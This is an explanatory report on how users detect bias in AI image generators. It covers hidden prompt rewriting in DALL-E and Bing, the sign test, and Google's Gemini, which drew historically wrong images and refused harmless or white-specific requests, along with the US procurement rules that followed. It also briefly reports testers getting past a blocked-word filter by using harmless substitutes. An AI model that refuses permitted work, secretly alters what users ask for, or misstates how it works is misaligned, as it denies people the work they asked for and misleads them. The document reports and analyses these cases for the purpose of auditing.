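Users could compare Twitter's crops with the full pictures, but a picture made by an image generator has no original to compare it with. Users also may not know what instructions the generator received, because some products edit the request first. In July 2022, users of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 found evidence of such editing by asking for a picture of a sign without specifying the words on it.

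### From request to picture

A request can go through four steps:

1. The user types it, for example "a CEO".
2. In some products, a fixed rule or a language model changes or extends the text before the image model receives it. This step is prompt rewriting.
3. The image model draws a picture from the resulting text.
4. Filters check the picture and may block it.

Many products also check the text before drawing anything, and some filters do more than block content. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a filter for sexual content. When the filter detects such content, the system sends the prompt back to the image model with a setting that steers the model towards a more acceptable picture.

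Someone who sees only the finished pictures can't tell which step caused a skew. Suppose users ask for "a CEO" many times and 80% of the pictures show men. The table gives three hypothetical ways the system could produce that figure.

| Cause | What happens | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Men make up 80% of the CEOs in the pictures the model learned from, and the model reproduces that share | 80% |
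| Rewriting | The model draws men and women equally often, but the rewriting step turns 60% of the requests into "a businessman" | 60% + half of the other 40% = 80% |
| Output filter | The model draws men and women equally often, but the filter wrongly blocks three-quarters of the pictures of women | 50 ÷ (50 + 12.5) = 80% |

Companies also filter the training data, which can make an existing skew worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two otherwise identical image models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for violent and sexual images. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. The filter had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that its data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men and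 that the filter itself was biased.

To correct this, OpenAI trained a classifier to predict whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one. If the classifier gave an 80% chance that a picture came from the full collection, that picture counted four times as much in training (80% ÷ 20%). With these weights, the change in the frequency of each word shrank to about 1%. The weights undid the effect of the filter but left the skew of the original collection, which OpenAI thought was the main reason the first model drew more male CEOs.

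### The sign test

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022, and some of these early users reported biased pictures. On 18 July the company responded with *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, which announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI did not say whether the technique changed the prompt, the model or the choice of pictures.

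The company reported that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It gave no starting figure, so if the number compares two percentages, the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

Users started looking for the mechanism the same day. Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, describe how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research ran similar tests, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A pixel-art version produced a woman with the word "FEMALE", and a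 stick-figure version produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

The test works because the prompt is an unfinished sentence, so a hidden word added to the end can appear as text in the image. If the product adds "black" to the end of Zhang's prompt, the image model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and may write the word on the sign as well as drawing a Black person. In an ordinary request for a firefighter, the same word would affect only the person, and the user would never see the word itself.

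Readable words on the sign were much stronger evidence of rewriting than a change in the mix of faces. OpenAI could also have made the faces more varied by retraining the model, or by generating extra pictures and showing a varied selection, so the faces alone did not favour any one explanation. But Jamie Simon, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that he rarely saw coherent text in generated pictures unless the prompt contained it. Suppose "black" appears on one sign in 1,000 when nobody adds words to the prompt, and on one in ten when the product does. A single such sign would then favour rewriting by 100 to 1.

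The signs were not conclusive evidence of prompt rewriting. DALL-E 2 may have learned to write "black" on signs from photographs of demonstrations, where placards often include the word, although this explains "FEMALE" less well. Users could have checked by specifying the person's race and gender, as in "a white man holding a sign that says". According to OpenAI, the technique should not apply to that prompt, so the stray words should become rare if rewriting had caused them.

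The test also could not show how often the product added words, which words it chose from, or whether it used a simple rule or a language model to add them. Baio inferred that OpenAI changed some prompts but not all. Users who saw nothing unusual could not conclude that the product had left their prompts unchanged. It might have put the extra word elsewhere in the prompt, or the image model might have garbled the word, since DALL-E 2 often drew the right letters in the wrong order.

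OpenAI had mentioned only prompts describing a person, but Baio's prompt described just a sign, which suggests that the rule applied more widely than the company had said.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The company refused to give the magazine access to run its own tests, so outsiders knew roughly what the technique did but could not check the weights.

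Unlike the users in the earlier cases, these users were auditing a remedy. Early users' complaints had helped bring it about, and others then worked out what kind of remedy it was. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder who explained the test on TikTok in August, was less harsh. She told The Daily Beast, in *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases*, that the technique was "a band-aid" that left the bias inside the model but made the results less biased than they would otherwise have been.

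### ChatGPT as a prompt writer

OpenAI documented the rewriting for DALL-E 3 in October 2023. ChatGPT turned the user's request into a longer prompt and sent that to the image model. Longer prompts produced better pictures, and rewriting also let OpenAI remove the names of public figures or describe branded objects in generic terms. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely.

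OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change the meaning of a request, introduce new biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that did not need any, such as a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles in a scene about tiny potato kings.

An added word can also affect more than the person it describes. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park, the park changed too. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her race. Describing him as African did not have a similar effect.

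Developers who used DALL-E 3 in their own programs could read the rewritten prompts. OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* told them that GPT-4 rewrote every prompt and that they could not switch this off. The system returned the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". Microsoft, which offered DALL-E 3 through its Azure service, did the same. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives the goal as "more diverse and higher-quality images" and includes an example in which "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" grew from six words to 86, with additions such as a sunset, the Space Needle and the snow-covered peak of Mount Rainier.

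Developers could read the rewritten prompt, so they did not need a sign test. In the OpenAI forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one complained that a request for OpenAI's logo on a green background had become "An emblem that depicts the concept of openness and artificial intelligence". The result was a green coin with a dollar sign. An OpenAI employee suggested starting the prompt by saying that the user needed to test extremely simple prompts and that no detail should be added. According to another forum thread, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, OpenAI's documentation recommended the same wording. This workaround relied on the language model following the instruction, so the prompt could still change.

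### "Ethnically ambiguous" on Bing

Microsoft also used DALL-E 3 in Bing Image Creator, where users seem to have come across hidden words without trying to expose them. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* dates the first example to 2 October 2023, the day before the date on OpenAI's system card. A user of X (formerly Twitter) noticed the phrase "ethnically ambiguous" in a generated picture. Two days later, users were remarking that when they asked for a cartoon with a caption but didn't specify the wording, the caption was usually the name of a race.

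The best-known example came on 26 November. A user had asked for a version of a meme in which people point swords at Homer Simpson, and the picture included the words "Ethinically Ambigaus". Know Your Meme describes the character as a Black Homer Simpson. The request named a specific cartoon character, so the product didn't need to fill in an unspecified person's race.

The phrase "ethnically ambiguous" is itself good evidence that something had added it to the prompt. A model could pick up "black" from photographs of real signs, but people seldom write "ethnically ambiguous" on anything. The misspelling is also consistent with this, since image models can easily get letters wrong when drawing a phrase from the prompt. DALL-E 3 was better at drawing text than earlier models, which may have made hidden words more likely to appear in its images.

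However, the source for these examples is weak. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, marks the entry as under evaluation, and anyone can fake a picture or misreport a prompt. The entry cites no confirmation from Microsoft or OpenAI. OpenAI's system card shows that ChatGPT added demographic descriptions for DALL-E 3, which makes the users' explanation likely, but it doesn't show that Bing used this phrase.

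### Measuring what rewriting changes

Because the rewritten prompt is text, researchers can examine it separately from the picture. In April 2024 Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, did this with DALL-E 3:

| Request | What the rewritten prompt said about the people | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|---|
| "a group of rich people" | In the example given, "a diverse group" | Slightly under half of 20 pictures had some variety of skin tone, with few people of Asian ancestry |
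| "rich people" | No mention of diversity | A general lack of diversity in ten pictures |
| "a successful person" | No ethnicity, gender or age in any of the 20 prompts | A person who appeared white, male and young in all 20 pictures |

The last row is the most useful because it separates the effects of the two steps. The rewriting step added the tailored suit and the city office, and the image model supplied the race, sex and age. Twenty pictures are enough to show this skew, because if fewer than 86% of such pictures showed young white men, all 20 would show them less than 5% of the time.

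The first row is harder to interpret because Baum and Villasenor describe only one of the rewritten prompts. The image model may have often failed to draw a diverse group when asked for one, or the rewriting step may have asked for one only some of the time. Baum and Villasenor also judged people's ancestry by eye.

The direction of the skew depends on the request. OpenAI's early trial of the same model had produced mainly women across all kinds of requests, whereas "a successful person" produced only men. An overall count of men and women could therefore look balanced while the results for individual requests were heavily skewed.

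OpenAI's own measurements focused on the rewritten prompts. The company scored several versions of the system on how closely they matched the behaviour it wanted, and warned that the scores are meaningful only when compared with one another.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewriting step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Original | Specially trained GPT-3.5 | 71.1 |
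| Tuned | None (the version released) | 64.0 |
| Tuned | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned | Specially trained GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions raised the score by about three points, while a second rewriting step added about 10 to 13. OpenAI released the version without the second step, citing speed, performance and user experience. Users who still found DALL-E 3's pictures skewed were using a version that OpenAI had scored well below its best option.

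The scores do not measure how closely the pictures match the request. A rewriting step could describe people exactly as OpenAI wanted and still spoil a picture of a logo. To measure both effects, an auditor could send the same requests with and without rewriting. Raters who don't know which pictures came from rewritten prompts could then count the people shown and judge how well each picture fits the original words. DALL-E 3 did not let users turn rewriting off, so the auditor would have had to use OpenAI's workaround and discard every case in which the returned prompt differed from the original.

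### The argument over disclosure

The case for rewriting prompts is mainly practical. DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and OpenAI said that removing the biases from such a collection was a difficult social and technical task. Changing an instruction is far cheaper than that and does not require training a new image model. Leaving prompts alone would not make a product neutral, because when a prompt does not specify what a person looks like, the image model follows its training data.

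Prompt rewriting is harder to defend when users don't know about it, because they can't tell their own request from what the product added. A user who gets a strange picture may try to fix a prompt that didn't cause the problem. Someone auditing the image model may credit it with balanced results that the added words produced. The same confusion arose in 2024 over pictures of people from Google's Gemini. In *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (Tom's Guide, 2024), a journalist sent similar requests to the underlying image model through another Google tool and got different results.

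Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told New Scientist in 2022 that people would always speculate about what a company had done if it wasn't open about it. The programmer John Carmack argued that companies should publish the rules behind such guardrails and "proudly stand behind" them, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024). The Decoder's earlier article *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called ChatGPT's rewriting "a stealth moderation system" because it could turn a prohibited request into an acceptable one instead of refusing it.

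A company can reply that disclosure makes its rules easier to evade, which is a serious objection for filters that block sexual or violent content. OpenAI's testers got past a block on such words by using harmless substitutes, such as "red liquid" for blood, and a published list of blocked words would make such gaps easier to find.

The objection is much weaker for demographic additions. OpenAI applied its 2022 technique only when the user had not specified race or gender, so anyone could avoid it by specifying them. OpenAI also gave developers a way to ask the rewriting step to leave a prompt alone. A company can show users the prompt it sent for their own picture without publishing its filtering rules, although users could still work out some of those rules by comparing many such prompts.

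Users who can see every word added to their prompts may still disagree about which words belong there. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL-E 3's default mix of people might not match the population of any particular culture or region.

### What image products disclose in 2026

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on 4 March 2026, and OpenAI lists the model as shut down on its *DALL·E 3* page. Its successors still rewrite prompts. OpenAI explains in its developer guide, *Image generation*, that when a conversational model creates a picture, it automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the revised text.

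Developers can also call OpenAI's image models directly, without a conversational model in between. OpenAI's *Images* reference page lists the revised prompt for this route as available "for `dall-e-3` only". Developers who call the newer models this way therefore get no revised prompt, and its absence doesn't show whether anything changed the original.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a clearer choice. According to xAI's *Image generation*, its conversational model writes the image prompt itself, but developers who already have an exact prompt can send it straight to the image model.

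OpenAI now publishes less about how its image generators represent people than it did in 2023. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that develops a basic prompt into a researched picture and turns many prohibited requests into safe ones. Neither that card nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) discusses the demographic mix of the people in the pictures or whether the system adds demographic terms to prompts. OpenAI may have stopped adding these terms or only stopped describing the practice. Developers could check by requesting "a CEO" 100 times through the conversational model and counting words for race and gender in the revised prompts.

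Like the sign test, that check can find only changes to the prompt's wording. If a company instead trains its image model to draw a more varied set of people, the prompt stays the same and no added word can appear on a sign. Outsiders know little about how Images 2.0 works internally, because OpenAI called it a "generalist model" without explaining its design, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*.

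## The 2024 backlash against Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from drawing people, less than two days after complaints about its pictures began to spread widely on X. Users had asked for pictures of America's Founding Fathers and received images of people of colour, while requests for white people often failed. Google admitted that the feature was wrong but did not fully explain in public how it worked. Seventeen months later President Trump cited pictures like these in an order governing which AI models US federal agencies may buy.

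### From launch to return

Google added image generation to its chatbot, Bard, at the start of February 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reports that Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February and that users began noticing problems shortly after the launch. The wave of posts came later, from the evening of 20 February through the following day.

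Morris (2024) collected several of these complaints in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. A former Google engineer wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Mike Wacker asked for pictures of the Founding Fathers, then for more historically accurate ones, and found the new ones even less accurate. Frank J. Fleming invited others to play a "new game" of trying to get Gemini to draw a Caucasian man, which he had not yet managed. Elon Musk called both Gemini and OpenAI "woke" and "racist".

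Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, replied on 21 February. He wrote that Google designed the feature to reflect its users around the world and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical settings needed more tuning. By the next morning, Google had decided that tuning the feature while it was live was not enough, and it paused the generation of all images of people.

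On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). On 27 February the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo, which *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) printed in full. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing. His memo covered text as well as images because users had by then also posted Gemini's written answers, including one that equated Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's.

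On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company would relaunch the feature within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Google did not bring it back until 28 August, six months later, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* says paying subscribers got early access first, in English only, with a newer image model called Imagen 3. They could not request minors or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Google wrote that it had improved its test sets and that its staff had tried to provoke bad outputs, but it gave no results.

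Free users waited even longer to generate images of people. Abner Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* found the feature working on only some free accounts a few weeks after the stable release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later model.

### The two failures Google admitted

Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He meant requests for a specific type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and requests set in a particular culture or period. He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones.

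Most of the circulated examples fit one of these failures. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) and The Decoder described the altered historical figures. Reason (2024) reported on the requests for images of scientists, and the New York Times opinion piece *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) listed other refusals.

| Request | Reported result | Failure it matches |
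|---|---|---|
| The Founding Fathers | Black men | A range where it was wrong |
| The pope | A woman, or a man who was not white | A range where it was wrong |
| "photo of a German soldier 1943" | Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms | A range where it was wrong |
| A white scientist | No picture, though Gemini drew Black and Hispanic scientists | Too much caution |
| A Norman Rockwell image | A lecture on "harmful stereotypes" | Too much caution |
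| A Caucasian man | Repeated failure | Either or both |

Some of the historical examples are stronger than others. The Founding Fathers were particular men whose portraits survive, so a single picture of them as Black men is enough for an instance-based claim. A German soldier of 1943 is a type of person, so the clearest error is a set of pictures with no white soldiers. A picture of a Black pope is a weaker example, because the request may not specify a period and a future pope could be Black.

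The requests for images of scientists support a claim based on comparison, because the user changed only the race. However, one set of results proves little. If Gemini refused one request in five at random, a user who asked once each for a white, a Black and a Hispanic scientist would have about a 13% chance of seeing only the white one refused (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8). The claim is credible mainly because people reported differences in the same direction with quite different requests, and because Google did not dispute it.

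Raghavan's account does not fully explain this pattern. General caution would have blocked images of white, Black and Hispanic scientists alike, so something made Gemini more likely to treat the word "white" as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", but he did not explain why it refused some groups more than others. He also wrote that the caution had grown "over time", but not whether it grew before or after the launch. If it grew afterwards, people who tested Gemini in its first week and in its third were testing different systems.

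### What users could see and what they inferred

Users showed that Gemini produced these pictures and refusals, and anyone with access could repeat the requests in a minute. But they shared examples rather than counts, so they didn't show how often this happened. Outsiders could no longer measure that after the pause because, unlike with Twitter's cropping model, they had no copy of the system to test.

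Many users concluded that Gemini was rewriting their prompts to add race and gender, as ChatGPT did for DALL-E 3. Some tried the sign test again. One request for a historically accurate medieval English king with a sign reportedly produced a sign that read "black african". Others asked the chatbot. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reported that Gemini replied, when asked about leprechauns, that it had added words such as "diverse" and specific ethnicities. This is weak evidence because chatbots can generate plausible but false accounts of how they work, but it has some value because the chatbot may have written the image prompt and still had the text available.

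The most detailed description of how Gemini produced images comes from anonymous Google employees interviewed by Mike Solana for *Google's Culture of Fear*. By their account, Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model used only for rewriting such requests. Google had trained that model on examples from a third language model, which followed several pages of instructions on diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become separate requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then checked the rewritten requests against safety rules, generated the pictures and checked those too.

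Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and he does not name these employees. The outline of his account is plausible because OpenAI had documented a similar step, but readers cannot check details such as the third model, which depend on the employees' word.

In Google's own explanation, Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean extra training, hidden instructions or a step that rewrites prompts. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* nevertheless presented rewriting as the established cause. It also advertised a podcast interview in which Hassabis would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity", but that wording is the newsletter's, not his. The Decoder wrote more cautiously that Google "appears" to use such a mechanism.

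Google's motive was even harder for outsiders to determine. The company confirmed that it wanted Gemini to show a range of people. Many critics inferred that its staff also wanted to remove white people from the pictures. The same outputs could come from a team with that aim or from one that wrote a crude rule without exceptions. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was not sure why its model "leans left in many cases" but that this was not intentional. A company would deny such a motive whether or not it was true, so his denial is weak evidence.

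Solana's sources told him that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. If this could be confirmed, it would be harder to call the outputs a surprise, but it would not show that the team wanted them.

### Whether this was an everyday audit

The episode fits the definition of everyday algorithm auditing because users started it and pressed Google until it acted. All four stages took about two days, whereas Twitter took six months after Colin Madland's post to begin testing uncropped previews. Google's decision was easier because the feature was three weeks old and the rest of the chatbot worked without it.

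Famous people also took part in other cases. Iran's foreign minister spread the complaint about Google Translate, and Apple's co-founder supported the one about the Apple Card. Musk's position was more unusual because he owned X, where much of the testing and discussion took place, and his company xAI made a competing chatbot, Grok. Unlike the critics of Yelp and Twitter, Google's critics had a site that Google did not control and whose owner had something to gain from their success.

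Politicians also took up the complaint. The New York Post put it on its cover, and the House Republicans' account reposted the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer. India's minister of state for electronics and IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, suggested that Gemini might have broken Indian law (IANS, 2024).

The case fits less well with the idea of everyday audits as counterpublics for disadvantaged groups. Many of the participants did not belong to the marginalised groups that Shen and colleagues had in mind, and they soon gained a supportive newspaper cover and the backing of members of Congress. Some would answer that conservatives are outsiders in the technology industry, but whether that makes them a disadvantaged group is a political question that testing Gemini cannot settle.

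If a system's refusals depend on the race in the request, that is the same kind of finding whichever race is affected. People may reasonably disagree about how much harm the refusals do, since refusing to draw white people does not add to a long record of leaving them out of pictures. That disagreement doesn't have to be settled to decide whether this was an audit. The case also shows that very conservative users, who were absent from the diary study of 23 people, can find and document faults that a company's own tests missed.

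People of colour also had grounds to object. Pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms associate them with a regime that treated them as inferior, and pictures of Black Founding Fathers obscure who held power in a country that enslaved Black people. Several employees told Solana that the Gemini team saw the real problem as the Nazi pictures, because they offended people of colour, rather than the absence of white people. If so, Google's staff and many of its critics wanted the feature withdrawn for different reasons.

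### How commentators interpreted the case

Some commentators saw the backlash as a justified exposure of bias. The statistician Nate Silver argued that people of any politics should worry when such an influential company releases a product so far from what its users want, because a few engineers and executives then hold a great deal of power. He added that the next such product might lean the other way. The New York Times piece defended the term "woke A.I." as a technical description, not an insult. It treated the pictures as one symptom of a worldview that also showed in Gemini's written answers. For example, the journalist Tim Carney found that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family.

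Carney's comparison is well designed as a test, but critics chose which written answers to publish, just as they had chosen which pictures to publish. Brin similarly said that any company's text model would produce some answers that "feel far left" if people tested it deeply enough. His remark is hardly a defence, since it would mean that the problem extends beyond Google.

Others saw the backlash mainly as a political campaign. Thao Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* connects it with an older culture war over diversity programmes in the technology industry. She goes back to the memo in which Google employee James Damore accused the company of "reverse discrimination". Platformer called the story "catnip for right-leaning culture warriors" but added that they at last had concrete evidence. This interpretation helps explain why the posts spread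 so far so fast, but it doesn't show that the complaint was wrong, because people can exploit accurate findings too.

Albergotti argued that the controversy "isn't really about bias". He said Google had made technical errors in the safeguards around its models while rushing to compete, and had not intended to produce images such as a female pope. Hassabis similarly called the feature "well-intended" but applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile World Live. Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but needed a lot of work, and that the people responsible probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

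An engineering failure is the best-supported explanation of the historical pictures, since a rule that adds variety without checking the period would produce exactly these results. A technical failure is not necessarily neutral, though, because engineers choose which mistakes to test for. Testing one request for the Founding Fathers and one for a white scientist before launch would probably have caught both faults, so the absence of such tests suggests that the team was checking for too little diversity but not for too much. Pichai also used the word "bias" in his memo.

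Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team and co-led it until the company fired her, combined two of these views in Time. She blamed the outputs on Google's inexpert strategy and wanted companies to do better, partly so they would stop giving the far right ammunition.

### From viral pictures to federal procurement

US Senator Cynthia Lummis wrote to Google about the affair in a letter that her office published. She asked whether the company would put factual accuracy above ideological viewpoints when training future models. She also criticised Google for making no public statement about Gemini's written answers.

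There was no binding rule until the next president, Donald Trump, signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order limits which language models federal agencies may buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said that day, as Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reported.

The presidential order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI. Its first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It does not name Gemini, but the details match. The order asserts as fact that the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". In February 2024, users could only infer something like this, whereas Google said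 it had aimed to show a range of people but had failed to make exceptions.

The order's second example is "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. This closely resembles a complaint about Gemini. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image* links to an earlier story in which Google apologised because Gemini refused to show the achievements of white people. If the order refers to the same incident, it presents Gemini as two different models.

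The Gemini pictures gave the order its most vivid examples, but Trump's administration opposed DEI well beyond AI and might have issued such an order without them.

Agencies must now buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers and historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can meet the second by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. A product that rewrote prompts openly would therefore be in a much better position to comply than one that did so secretly.

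The accuracy principle clearly determines how to depict the Founding Fathers, but not a person walking a dog, because no particular mix of dog walkers is the accurate one.

Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued the memo on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. He restated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second. His memo requires the following:

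- Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model.
- Vendors must supply their usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.
- Agencies must set up their own process for staff to report such outputs.

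An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, details of filters and the results of bias tests. The memo suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which resembles what Gemini's users did with scientists. But it sets no pass mark, so two agencies could judge the same results differently. Staff can report bad outputs through the reporting channels, but the channels don't help them compare reports or tell whether an output is part of a pattern.

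Although images made the issue famous, the rules barely cover image generators. The order applies to models that produce "natural-language responses". For image or voice generators, Vought's memo asks agencies to use the guidance for documentation requirements only "where practicable". The memo also exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where they can.

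Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the memo as in force from that date. Two weeks later, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised it in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and security, for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her second objection reflects the memo's wording, which requires agencies to change a current contract only "to the extent practicable" and lets them wait until they are about to extend it. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

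## What user audits detect and what they miss

Critics needed only one picture of a Black Founding Father to show that Gemini had made a mistake. Other complaints are much harder to settle. In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson compared his Apple Card credit limit with his wife's and said the card discriminated against women. New York's financial regulator took 16 months to report and analysed applications from nearly 400,000 people, but Hansson and other critics rejected its conclusion.

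### Four conditions for detection

Users have the best chance of finding a harm, and of being right about it, when four conditions hold:

1. One output shows the harm. The person who sees it can then recognise it without keeping a tally, and others can judge it from a screenshot. If the harm is a difference in rates, somebody has to collect results from many people, and most participants in an audit post only once.
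2. Other people can reproduce it. Each successful repetition makes a fluke or a faked screenshot less likely. People who can repeat a result can also change one part of the input at a time to look for the cause.
3. Recognising the harm requires no hidden data. Users need something to compare the output with. Booking.com guests had their own marks, but business owners on Yelp could not see how the site treated others who declined to advertise.
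4. The people affected can publish what they find. They need a place where others will see the report, and they must be able to describe the harm without giving up too much privacy or income.

The table applies these conditions to the main cases and adds what later evidence showed about the users' claim.

| Users' claim | One output shows it | Others can reproduce it | No hidden data needed | Those affected can publish | Was the claim right? |
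|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate turned condolences into congratulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas" | Yes | Partly, with similar photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Booking.com's lowest score was 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, in hotel reviews | Yes |
| Portrait AI turned people of colour white | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DALL-E 2 added hidden words to prompts | Yes, on a sign | Yes, with several tries | Partly | Yes | Yes |
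| Gemini changed the race of historical figures | Yes | Yes, until the pause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twitter's cropping favoured white faces | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a modest margin |
| Twitter's cropping favoured men | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it favoured women |
| Yelp punished owners who did not advertise | No | Partly | No | Yes | Unproven |
| The Apple Card discriminated against women | No | No | No | Yes | The regulator found no unlawful discrimination |

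All six claims that a single output could establish were correct, while the four that depended on comparing rates had mixed results. One reason is that anyone can look at a label or a picture, which leaves little room for error. However, the table can't prove that the conditions work, because they come from these same well-known cases and the scores are matters of judgement.

Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a remedy. Portrait AI's users met them and were still waiting for a fix when Li and colleagues wrote about them. Users who can test a claim may also test it poorly. The two claims about Twitter's cropping have identical scores, but measurement supported only the one about race.

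### Blind spots

Small differences in rates are almost invisible to the people they affect. Suppose a lender approves 80% of men and 76% of equally qualified women. It refuses 24,000 of every 100,000 women, but it would have refused 20,000 of them even at the men's rate. A refused woman therefore has a one-in-six chance of having lost the loan because of the gap, and she can't tell from her refusal letter whether she did. An auditor would need about 1,700 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

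The problem is worse when each person sees only their own result. Anyone can look at a Twitter preview, but normally only the applicant sees a credit limit, so people have to disclose their finances to compare limits. Married couples are among the few who do this routinely, which may be why the Apple Card complaint began with a couple. Research tools such as IndieLabel, which helps one person audit many outputs, are of little use if that person can't obtain the outputs.

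Some systems mainly harm people who do not use them. *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019) mentions a widely used health-care algorithm that made Black patients less likely than white patients to get important treatment. Patients do not operate such software, and it took a scientific study to reveal the bias. The same article describes an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Rejected applicants would have seen the decision but not how the tool had scored their résumés.

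Other harms come from not being shown something. In 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing adverts used legally protected characteristics, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). Someone who never receives an advert probably doesn't know it exists and has nothing to record as evidence.

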